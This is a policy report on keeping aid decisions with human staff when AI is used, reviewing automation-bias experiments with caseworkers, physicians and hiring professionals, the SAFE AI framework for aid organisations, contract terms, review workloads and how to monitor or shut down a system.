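If the official reads the report, the summary has only helped her find it. If she refuses the claim using the summary alone, she has delegated the finding that the police would protect the woman, even if she judged the woman's story carefully herself. That finding alone could be enough for a refusal. Although the test counts this as delegation, Article 22 would probably not help the woman, because the summary describes a country and contains no data about her, whereas SCHUFA's score was about OQ personally.

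### The case for formulas

A health worker measures around a small child's upper arm, and if the result is less than 115 millimetres, the child qualifies for treatment for severe malnutrition. Nobody thinks she has given up her judgement by following this rule. Aid organisations, like tax offices and schools, have always used formulas, and their defenders see a model as a more complicated formula. On this view, people exercised their judgement when they chose the rule, applying it treats similar cases alike, and they can change it when it works badly.

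In its draft guidance, the ICO accepts part of this argument. When a business decides in advance which payment cards to take, a till that rejects other cards only carries out that decision. The ICO contrasts this with a lettings platform that analyses people's rental history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour to determine who may rent an expensive home. The platform makes a decision because the outcome depends on an evaluation of the person.

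The tape is much closer to the payment cards. Anyone can read it, dispute the reading and measure again, and the people who set the threshold knew what it would do. Togo's officials chose to put the poorest first, but not how a thousand measures of phone use would translate into an estimate of poverty. A proxy means test falls between the tape and Togo's system. Its weights come from statistics, but they can fit on a page, and an official can remove any that seem absurd.

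Defenders of the model can reply that a minister does not need to understand every weight. If she knows that the model will miss about half of the poorest, finds the alternatives worse and approves it for six months, she has made a real decision and can reverse it. Full automation is therefore not always an abdication, and publishing a rule with known errors may be more honest than using a reviewer who approves everything.

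The minister chose the rule, but she did not decide the 7,100 individual cases below the cut-off, and neither did a reviewer who never opened them. An agency can defend those refusals as the result of a rule it chose, but it cannot also tell the families that a caseworker considered their cases. The defence fails if a supplier controls the rule and the agency cannot change it. It also fails if nobody has measured the rule's errors, because the officials then did not know what they were choosing.

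## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

A caseworker can have the evidence, time and authority to overrule the software and still not notice that it is wrong. Automation bias can lead people to accept wrong output, but they also reject correct output, which can hurt a family just as much. Researchers have measured both errors in experiments where they knew the right answers and controlled the advice people saw.

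The results bear on whether a person and software together make fewer errors than either would alone and, separately, on whether the person stops the most harmful errors. A tracing officer who corrects 50 misspelt names but passes on one false report of a death has reduced the number of errors but missed the most harmful one.

### Caseworkers and benefit officials

One of the experiments closest to aid work took place in Los Angeles in 2025. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations on the rules for food stamps, a US benefit that helps poor households buy food. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions, such as whether an elderly client may deduct the cost of travelling to a doctor. A control group of 31 worked unaided. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers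 had fixed these suggestions in advance to vary the share that was correct from 53% to 100%.

| Share of suggestions that were correct | Average share of questions caseworkers got right |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even poor suggestions helped on average, because unaided caseworkers got half of these questions wrong. But wrong suggestions cut accuracy by two-thirds on the questions caseworkers found easiest. Caseworkers who would have got 75% of those questions right alone would get only 25% right with wrong suggestions.

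Caseworkers also turned down many correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose with the chatbot's until the chatbot was right about 80% of the time, and then fell behind, a pattern Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, unaided caseworkers scored 22% and those with a perfect chatbot scored 65%, although they could have scored 100% by copying its answers.

The researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up, but in an office they could have checked a doubtful suggestion against the rulebook. They might also stop asking a chatbot for suggestions. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles in which use tended to decline over time.

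Adjudicators of unemployment claims in Colorado gained less from AI help. They often have to question a worker and an employer about why a job ended. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built a system that suggested topics to pursue and drafted the questions. In a randomised trial on real past claims, quality-assurance staff rated questions from the AI alone, from adjudicators using it, and from adjudicators working unaided.

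Adjudicators liked the system, and its questions were much better than those in the agency's old files. But adjudicators who used it worked no better or faster than the unaided group, though their work may have varied less from person to person. The unaided group's questions must therefore also have been better than the old ones, perhaps because people take more care in a trial. An aid agency that asked its staff for their opinions and compared the results with last year's would have concluded that the tool worked.

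### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Medical researchers have tested the effect of wrong advice more directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in mid-2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with unaltered advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

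The physicians still missed the errors, even though they had training, more than 12 minutes per case and no obligation to use the advice. Every physician had access to ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether those given flawed advice would have done better with none.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, address that gap by having participants answer before they saw any advice. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

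That is a clear gain on average, but the result is less reassuring for the 48 decisions in which the physician was right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of them. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing sources at random, so physicians who already found the AI's answer persuasive may have read its sources more generously.

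Some specialists resist bad advice much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. Only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The percentage is so low partly because the AI made only 120 errors, about one in ten of which misled a pathologist. That is still a good record, but the pathologists could examine the same sample as the AI, an advantage many aid workers lack.

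Two trials followed clinicians treating real patients. In one, a chatbot helped doctors when patients moved from primary care to a specialist. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that these doctors' clinical notes were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors without the chatbot, which suggests that they did not simply adopt its assessments. The paper does not report what they did when an assessment was wrong.

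In the other trial, at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, the software checked the clinician instead of the other way round. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by staff of the clinics and of OpenAI, describes the tool as a safety net that looks for possible errors in a clinician's notes and decisions. For the trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed more than 9,000 patients for two weeks (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

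Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the AI but could easily have been due to chance. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, but they were no more likely to diagnose acute malnutrition in young children, one of the conditions that matter most in an emergency.

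An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts. It rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. Because so few alerts were bad, most of those 716 must be cases where clinicians didn't fully follow good advice. Kenyan clinical officers train for three years and often work without a senior colleague to consult, so they resemble aid staff more closely than hospital specialists do.

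### Recommendations that discriminate

Reviewers are also supposed to stop software from treating groups unfairly. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in 2023 with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. One group decided alone, one had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and one had advice from a "generic" model that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

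Professionals followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one, so the warning made no visible difference. The discriminatory model biased their choices against women and Italians. The fair model removed the bias against men that the unaided group had shown, but not the preference for Germans.

Even when a model rated one applicant well above the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. People ignored much of the advice, but some of its prejudice still influenced their choices, as did their own preferences.

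The payment scheme may explain part of this. Participants earned more when the applicants they chose had performed well in an earlier task, and most would have earned more by following either model completely, so they had no financial reason to be fair. In later interviews, professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI and put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An aid worker whose manager praises punctual distributions faces a similar conflict. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient and "may even perpetuate" discrimination.

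In another hiring experiment, at the University of Washington, participants followed biased advice more closely. They chose three of five candidates to interview, and the four qualified candidates had equal credentials. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, the choices reflected the AI's racial bias. Because the credentials were equal, participants had little besides the AI's advice to guide them. A reviewer comparing two families with nearly identical scores also has little else to guide the choice.

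Earlier research had suggested that people accept advice selectively. In Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people did not defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, but civil servants did not. This may be because the researchers tested the civil servants soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used an algorithm while wrongly accusing thousands of families of benefit fraud. If that explanation is right, people can learn to be wary of biased advice, at least after a national scandal.

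### Are two better than one?

Research on automation bias began with aircraft cockpits and other settings where a person monitors a machine. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises two influential reviews. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attributed over-reliance in aviation, medicine and military work to limited attention, and Goddard and colleagues (2012) documented it among clinicians advised by software. Later experiments showed that the same people may trust software too much in one case and too little in the next.

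In a 2019 study, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict the behaviour of criminal defendants with the help of a computer's risk score. The participants' predictions were less accurate than the score alone. They also judged the score's accuracy poorly, so they could not tell when to depart from it.

A much larger review supports the same conclusion. Wilson and colleagues report that Vaccaro and colleagues examined more than a hundred studies and found that people and AI together performed significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while combinations did better at creating things such as text. Combinations lost accuracy when the AI was better than the person and gained when the person was better. People can ignore the software's mistakes when they know more than it does, but tend to overrule it in the wrong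 places when they know less.

Trials with language models mostly fit this pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two by Goh and colleagues, in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses but did improve their treatment decisions, which took longer. Doctors with GPT-4 did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone in either trial. The dermatology study had similar results. The AI was right about 88% of the time on the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the sources, and physicians using it averaged 82.6% across the whole study.

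The reviews and trials undermine the familiar promise that AI and human judgement together give the best of both, but they do not mean that an organisation should remove the person. An organisation can choose between a person with AI and a person without it, and the Los Angeles caseworkers and the dermatologists clearly did better with AI.

Average accuracy also gives all errors equal weight. Suppose a tool helps a protection team classify 100 more reports correctly, mostly by moving minor complaints to the right department, but leads the team to dismiss two reports of rape that staff would otherwise have recognised. The team would be more accurate overall but would put people in more danger. To detect this, researchers have to count separately the cases in which the software led a person to abandon a correct judgement, as Chanda and colleagues did.

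### What helps a reviewer notice

Independent evidence seems to help reviewers most. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some reported families. Call screeners, who decide which reports to investigate, were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. Unlike most other studies, this one examined real decisions.

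People also defer more when an answer is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The review reports a higher rate of false agreement among junior trainees and non-specialists. It also cites an experiment with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy well below what they achieved without AI.

Experience helps reviewers catch the machine's mistakes, but even experienced reviewers can miss many of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

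Because attention is limited, a heavy workload probably makes reviewers miss more mistakes. The Pakistani physicians show that having time doesn't ensure that reviewers catch mistakes, but aid staff may have much less of it. A reviewer with one minute per file can hardly compare a household's score with its interview notes, and the 20 seconds alleged in the Lavender case would allow little more than reading a name.

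Explaining how an AI works often doesn't help people resist its bad advice. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not fix this. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. A warning about a particular case may work better than a general warning like the one the Italian and German professionals received. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that cues about accuracy, including a traffic light for each recommendation, produced a gain of 7.6 points in a 2026 trial with 72 physicians.

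Having people commit to an answer before they see the software's gives them something to compare it with and leaves a record of what they thought, but it doesn't always stop them from abandoning a correct answer. The dermatologists answered first and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Both arrangements beat conventional resources, so the evidence for a particular order is weaker than intuition suggests.

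### The trouble with software that is nearly always right

Better software makes fewer errors, but those that remain can be harder to catch. Suppose software suspends 1,000 ration cards after flagging their holders as having registered twice. A reviewer checks every suspension and restores 80% of the wrongly suspended cards, but she also mistakenly restores 5% of the correctly suspended ones.

| | Software wrong in 100 cases | Software wrong in 10 cases |
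|---|---|---|
| Wrongful suspensions she reverses | 80 | 8 |
| Wrongful suspensions she misses | 20 | 2 |
| Correct suspensions she reverses by mistake | 45 | about 50 |
| Errors without her | 100 | 10 |
| Errors with her | 65 | about 52 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns. She removes about a third of all errors with the worse software, but multiplies them by five with the better software. In both cases she gives food back to 80% of the families who wrongly lost it, so she may be worth employing even with the better software. A reviewer can therefore stop most of the worst errors while making decisions less accurate overall.

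She is unlikely to keep working the same way, though. With the better software, about six of every seven cards she restores belong to real duplicates. Her manager will notice, and she may conclude that the software is usually right. That is reasonable given her experience, but it makes her more likely to approve the next wrongful suspension. If she handles 50 cards a day, she sees a wrongful suspension only every other day, so she gets little practice at recognising them. The remaining errors may also be the most plausible ones, such as mistaking two sisters-in-law who share a phone and a recorded birth date for the same person.

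The experiments partly support this account. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and many radiologists then accepted the wrong ones that followed. But the pathologists resisted most errors from an AI that was wrong only 2% of the time, and the Los Angeles caseworkers kept rejecting suggestions from a chatbot that was always correct. High accuracy therefore does not always make people complacent. The danger is greatest when they cannot easily check the output themselves.

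### Green's case against relying on oversight

Drawing on research of this kind, Ben Green argues that most people cannot perform the oversight that government policies require of them. In his view, these policies do harm because they make faulty software look safe. As Wilson and colleagues quote him, they "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and to avoid accountability for the damage. A manager who would never let an inaccurate model remove families by itself may accept the same model once a caseworker has to approve each removal.

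Green wants "a shift from human oversight to institutional oversight" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025, *AI and Human Oversight*). Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the people overseeing it can do what the agency expects of them. The public could then examine the proposal and reject it.

The newer experiments support a weaker form of the first part of his argument. People do catch some errors. The dermatologists resisted about two-thirds of the wrong answers that contradicted their own right ones, and the Pennsylvania call screeners noticed faulty scores without any warning. But performance varies so much between tasks that an organisation cannot assume its own reviewers will do well. These experiments also do not test the claim about loopholes, which concerns how managers choose software. That claim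 is plausible, particularly where money is short, but it rests more on reasoning about incentives than on measurement.

Removing the reviewer would not fix a bad model either. Families would lose whatever protection she gave them, and the agency might gain only a more accurate description of its process. Green's proposal is most useful as a rule about the order of decisions. An agency should first establish that the software is good enough for the task, then test how many errors reviewers catch before counting human review as a safeguard.

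### From the clinic to the field office

None of these experiments tested aid workers deciding who receives help. The accounts from the International Rescue Committee and the Austrian Red Cross show that their reviewers catch some of the AI's errors, but not how many they miss.

Wrong advice misled food-stamp caseworkers in California, physicians in Pakistan and radiologists, so there is little reason to think aid workers would be different. The size of the effect is much less certain. The Pakistan experiment planted errors in half of the recommendations, and the mammogram study in 12 of the last 40, far more than most software makes. Such error rates are realistic for a poverty model like Togo's, which was wrong about half of the people it selected, but not for a good tool that finds duplicate records.

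Reviewers in field offices also face difficulties that the experiments did not include. They may be exhausted, work in a second language and review hundreds of files before a distribution. They seldom learn how a decision turned out, because a family that wrongly lost its place may never come back. But an aid worker who has visited a camp every week for a year may know that a "missing" household is sharing a neighbour's tent. Indonesian villagers used similar knowledge to rank their neighbours, though they identified the poorest no better than a formula did.

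How well these findings apply to humanitarian work depends on what the reviewer can see. Someone who compares two registration photographs is much like a pathologist with a tissue sample, and should catch many errors if the queue is short. An asylum official who reads an AI summary with a link to its source is more like the dermatologists. The link could make her more confident in a false statement that the source seems to support.

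Poverty scores are the hardest case because reviewers have no correct answers to check them against. Experimenters know which diagnosis is correct, but an aid agency would have to survey a household to learn how poor it is, and staff might still disagree about what counts as need. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) makes a similar point about discrimination in hiring, where it is hard to establish that an AI has unduly swayed a reviewer because the right outcome is uncertain. A caseworker who sees only a score based on a thousand measures of phone use has no independent evidence and no good way to learn when she was wrong. She will probably approve almost everything or make changes that are little better than guesses.

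## How can an aid organisation keep the decision with its staff?

Before a caseworker opens her first file, managers have decided what the software may do, what the supplier may change and how many files she has to finish in a day. These decisions do much to determine whether she can overrule the software. An organisation that wants its staff to make the decisions has to plan for this from when it first considers a system until it switches the system off.

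*SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary framework for aid organisations published in May, describes one way to keep the decision with staff. CDAC Network, an alliance for trustworthy information in crises, developed it with the Alan Turing Institute and Humanitarian AI Advisory, using UK government funding. The framework divides a system's life into four stages: defining the problem, design, development and operation. Each stage has a decision gate, where someone must decide whether the project may continue. For example, suppose an agency wants software to rank 10,000 households for cash payments.

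### Before the purchase

Staff first have to describe the problem without mentioning AI. For example, they could say "We cannot tell which families have run out of food" rather than "we need a scoring model". McElhinney and colleagues also list conditions under which an organisation should pause, redesign or stop unless it can fix them. Two of these are that nobody can say who is responsible for the decisions and that the software would replace essential human judgement.

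The list also includes projects justified mainly by urgency, cost pressure or a donor's expectations. After the aid cuts of 2025, this probably describes projects at many agencies. The agency in the example would need evidence that the software finds more of the hungriest families than its current method does.

Next, the agency assigns the project to one of three risk tiers.

| Tier | Kind of use | Usual time needed | Main requirements |
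|---|---|---|---|
| 1, baseline | Internal, advisory and easy to reverse | 1 to 2 days | Short impact assessment and short public record |
| 2, enhanced | Influences priorities, selection for aid or operations, with people overseeing it | 1 to 2 weeks | Full assessment and record, technical checks, some work with communities |
| 3, high-risk | Directly affects access to aid, protection or information, or runs automatically at scale | Varies | As for tier 2, plus continuous monitoring, full co-design with communities and probably outside specialists |

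The same technology can belong in different tiers. Translating a report is usually low-risk, but an error in live translation during medical triage could kill a patient.

The cash ranking could go in tier 2 or tier 3. It directly affects who is paid, but a manager could argue that people are overseeing it because a caseworker will approve the list. The choice of tier may then depend on the caseworker's review, even though nobody has measured how well the caseworker does it. This is a small version of the loophole Ben Green warned about. McElhinney and colleagues tell teams to choose the higher tier when in doubt, which is the right choice here.

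The minimum human oversight depends on how much harm an error could do. If the potential harm is low and the use is internal, staff may act on the output after a light check, such as reading a sample. In every other case, they must treat outputs as "recommendations for a human expert to evaluate". For example, if an agency uses AI to rank families for aid, a mistake could leave a family without money for food, so an expert needs to evaluate the results. However, the rule sets no minimum time for each case, so an expert given a week to review 10,000 cases could formally comply without evaluating them properly.

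The impact assessment covers the project at checkpoints before launch. The team must first show that the problem is real and the data are adequate, and later that the design limits the harms the team has foreseen. The people who build the system cannot also approve its launch, but an existing risk committee can. If the committee refuses, the team records why, which helps staff resist later sales pitches.

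The companion *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) advises organisations and communities to agree on things the system must never do. One example is a ban on using AI outputs in life-altering decisions. Taken literally, this would stop an aid agency from using AI to rank hungry families at all. A narrower rule, such as "nobody loses aid without a visit", would be easier to follow and to check.

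### What the contract has to secure

An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. McElhinney and colleagues want the contract to let the agency, or an outsider acting for it, inspect the model's documentation, the origin of its training data, its logs and its performance. This right should continue for a set period after the contract ends. The contract should also state who is liable when an error harms affected people, and require that the agency get its data back in a usable form when it leaves.

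The clause on updates may be the most useful one for a caseworker. If the supplier replaces the model, what she has learned about the old one's mistakes may no longer apply. The supplier should therefore announce material changes and explain their effects, and the agency should be able to postpone an update to a high-risk system until it has tested the new version.

McElhinney and colleagues advise agencies not to buy from a supplier that refuses these terms. A small charity has little influence over a large technology company, so they also suggest that organisations put joint pressure on suppliers. An agency can avoid some of its dependence on a supplier by using an open-weight model, which it can download and run itself. The agency then controls updates, but it needs its own engineers and has no supplier to hold to a contract.

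Access Now found that AI mostly enters aid organisations without a procurement decision, and good contracts do not help in those cases. The agency therefore needs an inventory that includes free chatbot accounts and AI features inside older products. It can add the missing terms when the contracts for those products come up for renewal.

The right to audit is also less useful to an agency that cannot leave its supplier. An agency without a clear exit strategy, such as the World Food Programme at the time of its 2025 audit, cannot credibly threaten to switch suppliers when it finds a fault. Without audit rights, an agency cannot inspect the model and so cannot honestly vouch for it to communities.

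### A queue that may not reject anyone

The agency also has to decide what the software may do with its results. Under Nowak's rule for AllotNet, the software may queue households for review but may not reject them, because technology can safely change work quickly where a mistake leads to a wasted trip, but not where someone would lose their aid. Nowak cites Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as evidence that the rule should be a firm limit.

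AllotNet's planner builds the queue by considering up to 81 packages for each household. The packages combine three levels of support, three payment schedules, three durations and three forms of aid: cash, vouchers or food. A model predicts how each package would change the household's situation, and the planner calculates the package's value, W:

W = (0.5 + 0.5r) × Σ βⱼdⱼ

Here dⱼ is the predicted fall in need on criterion j, βⱼ is that criterion's weight, and r is a prediction, between 0 and 1, of how well the improvement will last. The planner divides W by each package's cost and funds packages from the highest ratio down until the money runs out. A person sets the weights, can veto any result and can ask which criteria mattered most. Outsiders cannot judge the criteria until 2030, because Nowak is withholding all seven to avoid influencing participants in a related study.

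Nowak gave the planner a budget of $12 million and ran it on 400,000 simulated households. It chose packages for 109,650 (40%) of the 272,508 households that could not cover their basic needs, and for only 384 of the 1,000 households with the highest need scores.

The other 616 had almost the same scores but cost more to help. Their median monthly budget for basic needs was $163, compared with $105 for those the planner chose. Household size explains much of this, because closing the same relative gap counts equally for a household of two and a household of eight but costs more for the larger one. One household that ranked 281st for need and lacked 97% of its basic budget got nothing. Another ranked 221,544th and lacked only 6%, but got a package because filling its gap cost just $40.

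Nowak reports this openly and warns that reviewers must know how the queue is ranked. The cheapest improvements come first, so a reviewer who assumed that the neediest came first would misread the list.

### When the money runs out

If software ranks new applicants and the budget runs out at place 2,900, a family in place 6,000 gets nothing unless staff intervene, so its low rank has the same effect as a rejection. If software instead proposes to remove a family from a food register and nobody responds, the asymmetric rule keeps the family's food coming. The rule therefore protects people who already receive aid much better than people who are applying for it.

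A place in the queue can still have some value. If a donor sends more money in June, the agency can continue down the list, whereas a family it had formally refused might have to apply again. This is true only while the agency keeps the queue open and its data up to date.

Reviewers could also move families up the queue, but there may be far too many files to read. In Nowak's simulation, 162,858 households in need had no package. Reading their files at 20 minutes each would take one person about 54,000 hours, or 27 years of full-time work. Reading only the files of the 616 high-need households that the planner passed over would take 205 hours. An agency could give reviewers that shorter list by showing each household's need rank beside its place in the queue.

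When the money for a round runs out, a named manager should close the queue by recording the place below which nobody will be paid. Otherwise, nobody is accountable for refusing aid to the thousands of families below it.

Nowak also tested an optional gate that restricts eligibility to the 15% or 30% of households with the highest need scores. In a simulated population of 10,000, the 30% gate cut the share of food-insecure households that the planner missed from 36% to 24%. But on survey data from displaced people in Kismayo, Somalia, it raised that share from 23% to 38%. The gate is also hard to reconcile with the asymmetric rule, because it automatically denies packages to everyone below the threshold. An agency that used it would need staff who could exempt families from it.

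These results show how the planner behaves, but not whether it would help real people. Nowak trained the model on 5.6 million simulated sessions, using moral preferences Nowak had written in advance, and the predicted effects of aid come from another simulation. The only real users so far were 12 people who tried the system before launch, and Nowak excluded their answers. The test on survey data from four countries used real households but still relied on simulated effects of aid. The tool that would let reviewers ask "why?" is still future work, so nobody knows whether they would notice the large families that rank near the top for need but are missing from the payment list.

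### The hours that review takes

Whether the agency can review all 10,000 households is partly a matter of arithmetic. The number of reviewers it needs is

R = N × t / (60 × H)

where N is the number of cases, t is the minutes spent on each, and H is the hours each reviewer has before the deadline. The table assumes that payments start in four weeks and that a reviewer can manage 30 hours of careful reading a week, so H is 120.

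| Minutes per case | Total hours | Reviewers needed | What a reviewer could realistically do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,333 | 28 | Read the file and telephone the family |
| 10 | 1,667 | 14 | Read the file and compare it with older records |
| 5 | 833 | 7 | Skim the file |
| 1 | 167 | 2 | Read the name and the score |

Few field offices could spare 28 people for a month. If each staff hour cost the agency $10, the 20-minute review would cost $3.33 per household. That is close to the $4 typical for a household survey in published studies, and a survey would give the agency new evidence, while reviewers may only reread what it already has. An agency that has 3,333 hours available for review should therefore first consider using them on a better way of selecting people.

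With one minute per case, staff would do little more than sign off. In the same 167 hours, they could review 500 cases for 20 minutes each. If the agency chose those 500 households at random, it would learn much more about the software's errors than by glancing at all 10,000.

Staff can review every case when there are few cases, or when they would have to handle each one anyway. Checking 400 suspected duplicate records would take 133 hours, about a month's work for one reviewer. Protection referrals, refugee claims and possible matches for a missing person already need individual attention.

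When an agency ranks thousands of households, its staff have to exercise most of their control by setting and auditing the ranking rule. Officials choose the criteria, the cut-off and the period for which the rule applies, and they measure its errors before using it. Reviewers can then concentrate on fewer cases. The agency might review 400 randomly chosen households below the cut-off, another 600 closest to it, 150 current recipients who would lose their aid, and 450 families that complain. These 1,600 cases would take 533 hours, or five reviewers for four weeks.

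It should also hold back some payments, perhaps 150, so that reviewers can move families up without taking money from others.

### Making the review work

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the software's answer has the most direct evidence of any measure, though the dermatologists who did this still gave up some of their correct answers. It suits protection referrals, where the caseworker can decide whether a report is urgent, but is less suited to rankings, because nobody can tell from a single file whether a family belongs in place 2,000 or 4,000.

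An agency can measure how many errors its reviewers miss by planting known ones. It could add 20 invented files to every 1,000, each with a plausible but wrong recommendation. If reviewers catch 14, their detection rate is about 70%, although with so few files the true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Researchers used planted errors to measure the Pakistani physicians' performance, but they did not test whether planting them routinely keeps people alert. At airports, software routinely inserts images of fake weapons into the X-ray scans that security staff check. The agency should tell aid workers that it plants files, and it must make sure that no invented case leads to a real payment or removal.

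Checking a random sample of households below the cut-off reveals families whom reviewers would otherwise never see. If a check of 200 refusals found 43 eligible households, as in the 10,000-household district, the agency could conclude that it had wrongly left out between roughly 1,100 and 1,900 families. Even if the check found none, about 100 of the 7,100 refused households could still be eligible, since a sample of 200 cannot rule out an error rate of 1.5%. These figures assume that a visit or interview establishes who is eligible. Rereading the data behind the score would tend to repeat the score's mistakes.

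A sample is useful only if someone acts on the result. The agency should decide beforehand what result would make it stop, for example if more than a quarter of the refused households it visits qualify. If it waits for the results, managers with a distribution coming up will be tempted to accept any figure.

Records of overrides are harder to interpret. McElhinney and colleagues tell donors to check that caseworkers sometimes overrule the software, but they also count consistent override rates as a possible sign of harm, since steady disagreement may mean that the software keeps making the same mistake. The log should therefore include the reason for each change and the time spent on the file. Requiring reasons only for overrides could discourage staff from disagreeing, so the agency could also require a short reason for a random sample of approvals.

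The experiments on reviewers did not test whether sampling or override logs improve decisions. Both mainly help staff find problems, and staff still have to correct them.

### The power to stop the system

McElhinney and colleagues require the organisation, before launch, to name a person who may pause, change or close the system and to record what level of performance it considers acceptable. Without that record, nobody could tell later whether the system had got worse. The organisation should start with a small pilot and test the system in the languages people speak, because translation software may drop a "not" from a less common language, turning "my husband has not come back" into its opposite.

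AI agents need stricter limits because they carry out several steps in a row. The agency must define which actions need a person's approval, keep a full log, test an off switch and assign responsibility for each automated step. If an agent had needed approval to merge two records, a finance officer might have noticed that the records belonged to two sisters-in-law before one family lost its payment.

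Staff need a workable manual fallback to be able to use their authority to stop the system. A running programme can return to last month's list of recipients, but a new one needs a simple rule, such as paying households with young children first. A simple rule may work nearly as well as the model, as selection by occupation did in the Togo simulation.

Staff also need practice working without the system. McElhinney and colleagues warn that people who rely on a forecasting system for a long time may lose some of their ability to analyse a situation themselves. The agency could run the selection by hand at one site every three months, which would maintain those skills and show how long the manual process takes.

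### Monitoring without an outside auditor

Once running, high-volume or public-facing systems in tiers 2 and 3 need a formal review at least every three months. Staff should also read a selection of outputs or action logs from language models and AI agents every month. Systems need an immediate review after events such as a model update, a series of complaints or a sudden change in the population. If 50,000 people flee into the district in a week, a model trained on settled families may fail even though the software hasn't changed.

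Each review ends with a recorded decision to continue using the system, make an operational change, refer the problem to the supplier, pause the system or close it. McElhinney and colleagues also warn against being reassured by a long period without reported incidents, because the reporting itself may have failed.

The organisation records the evidence in a Transparency Card, which it publishes before launch and then keeps up to date. The card covers the system's purpose, data, test results, known risks and incidents, and names the people responsible for it. Donors can ask for the card when they consider a grant, and the common format lets them compare organisations.

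So far, though, organisations check themselves. As of May 2026, the framework's developers were still consulting donors about independent audit, which was planned for a second phase. An agency can therefore publish a complete card while its reviewers approve every name, and outsiders might not find out. McElhinney and colleagues acknowledge that internal processes cannot verify themselves. Until auditors exist, two agencies in the same district could check samples of each other's refusals. This would be cheaper than a full audit, though each might be reluctant to embarrass a partner.

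### Closing the system

An agency may shut down a system because it has failed, funding has run out or the supplier has left the market. The agency then has to record the reason, arrange another way to do the work, retrieve its data and inform the people affected. Much of this depends on the contract. Without a right to export data in a usable form, the agency might have to register 10,000 households again.

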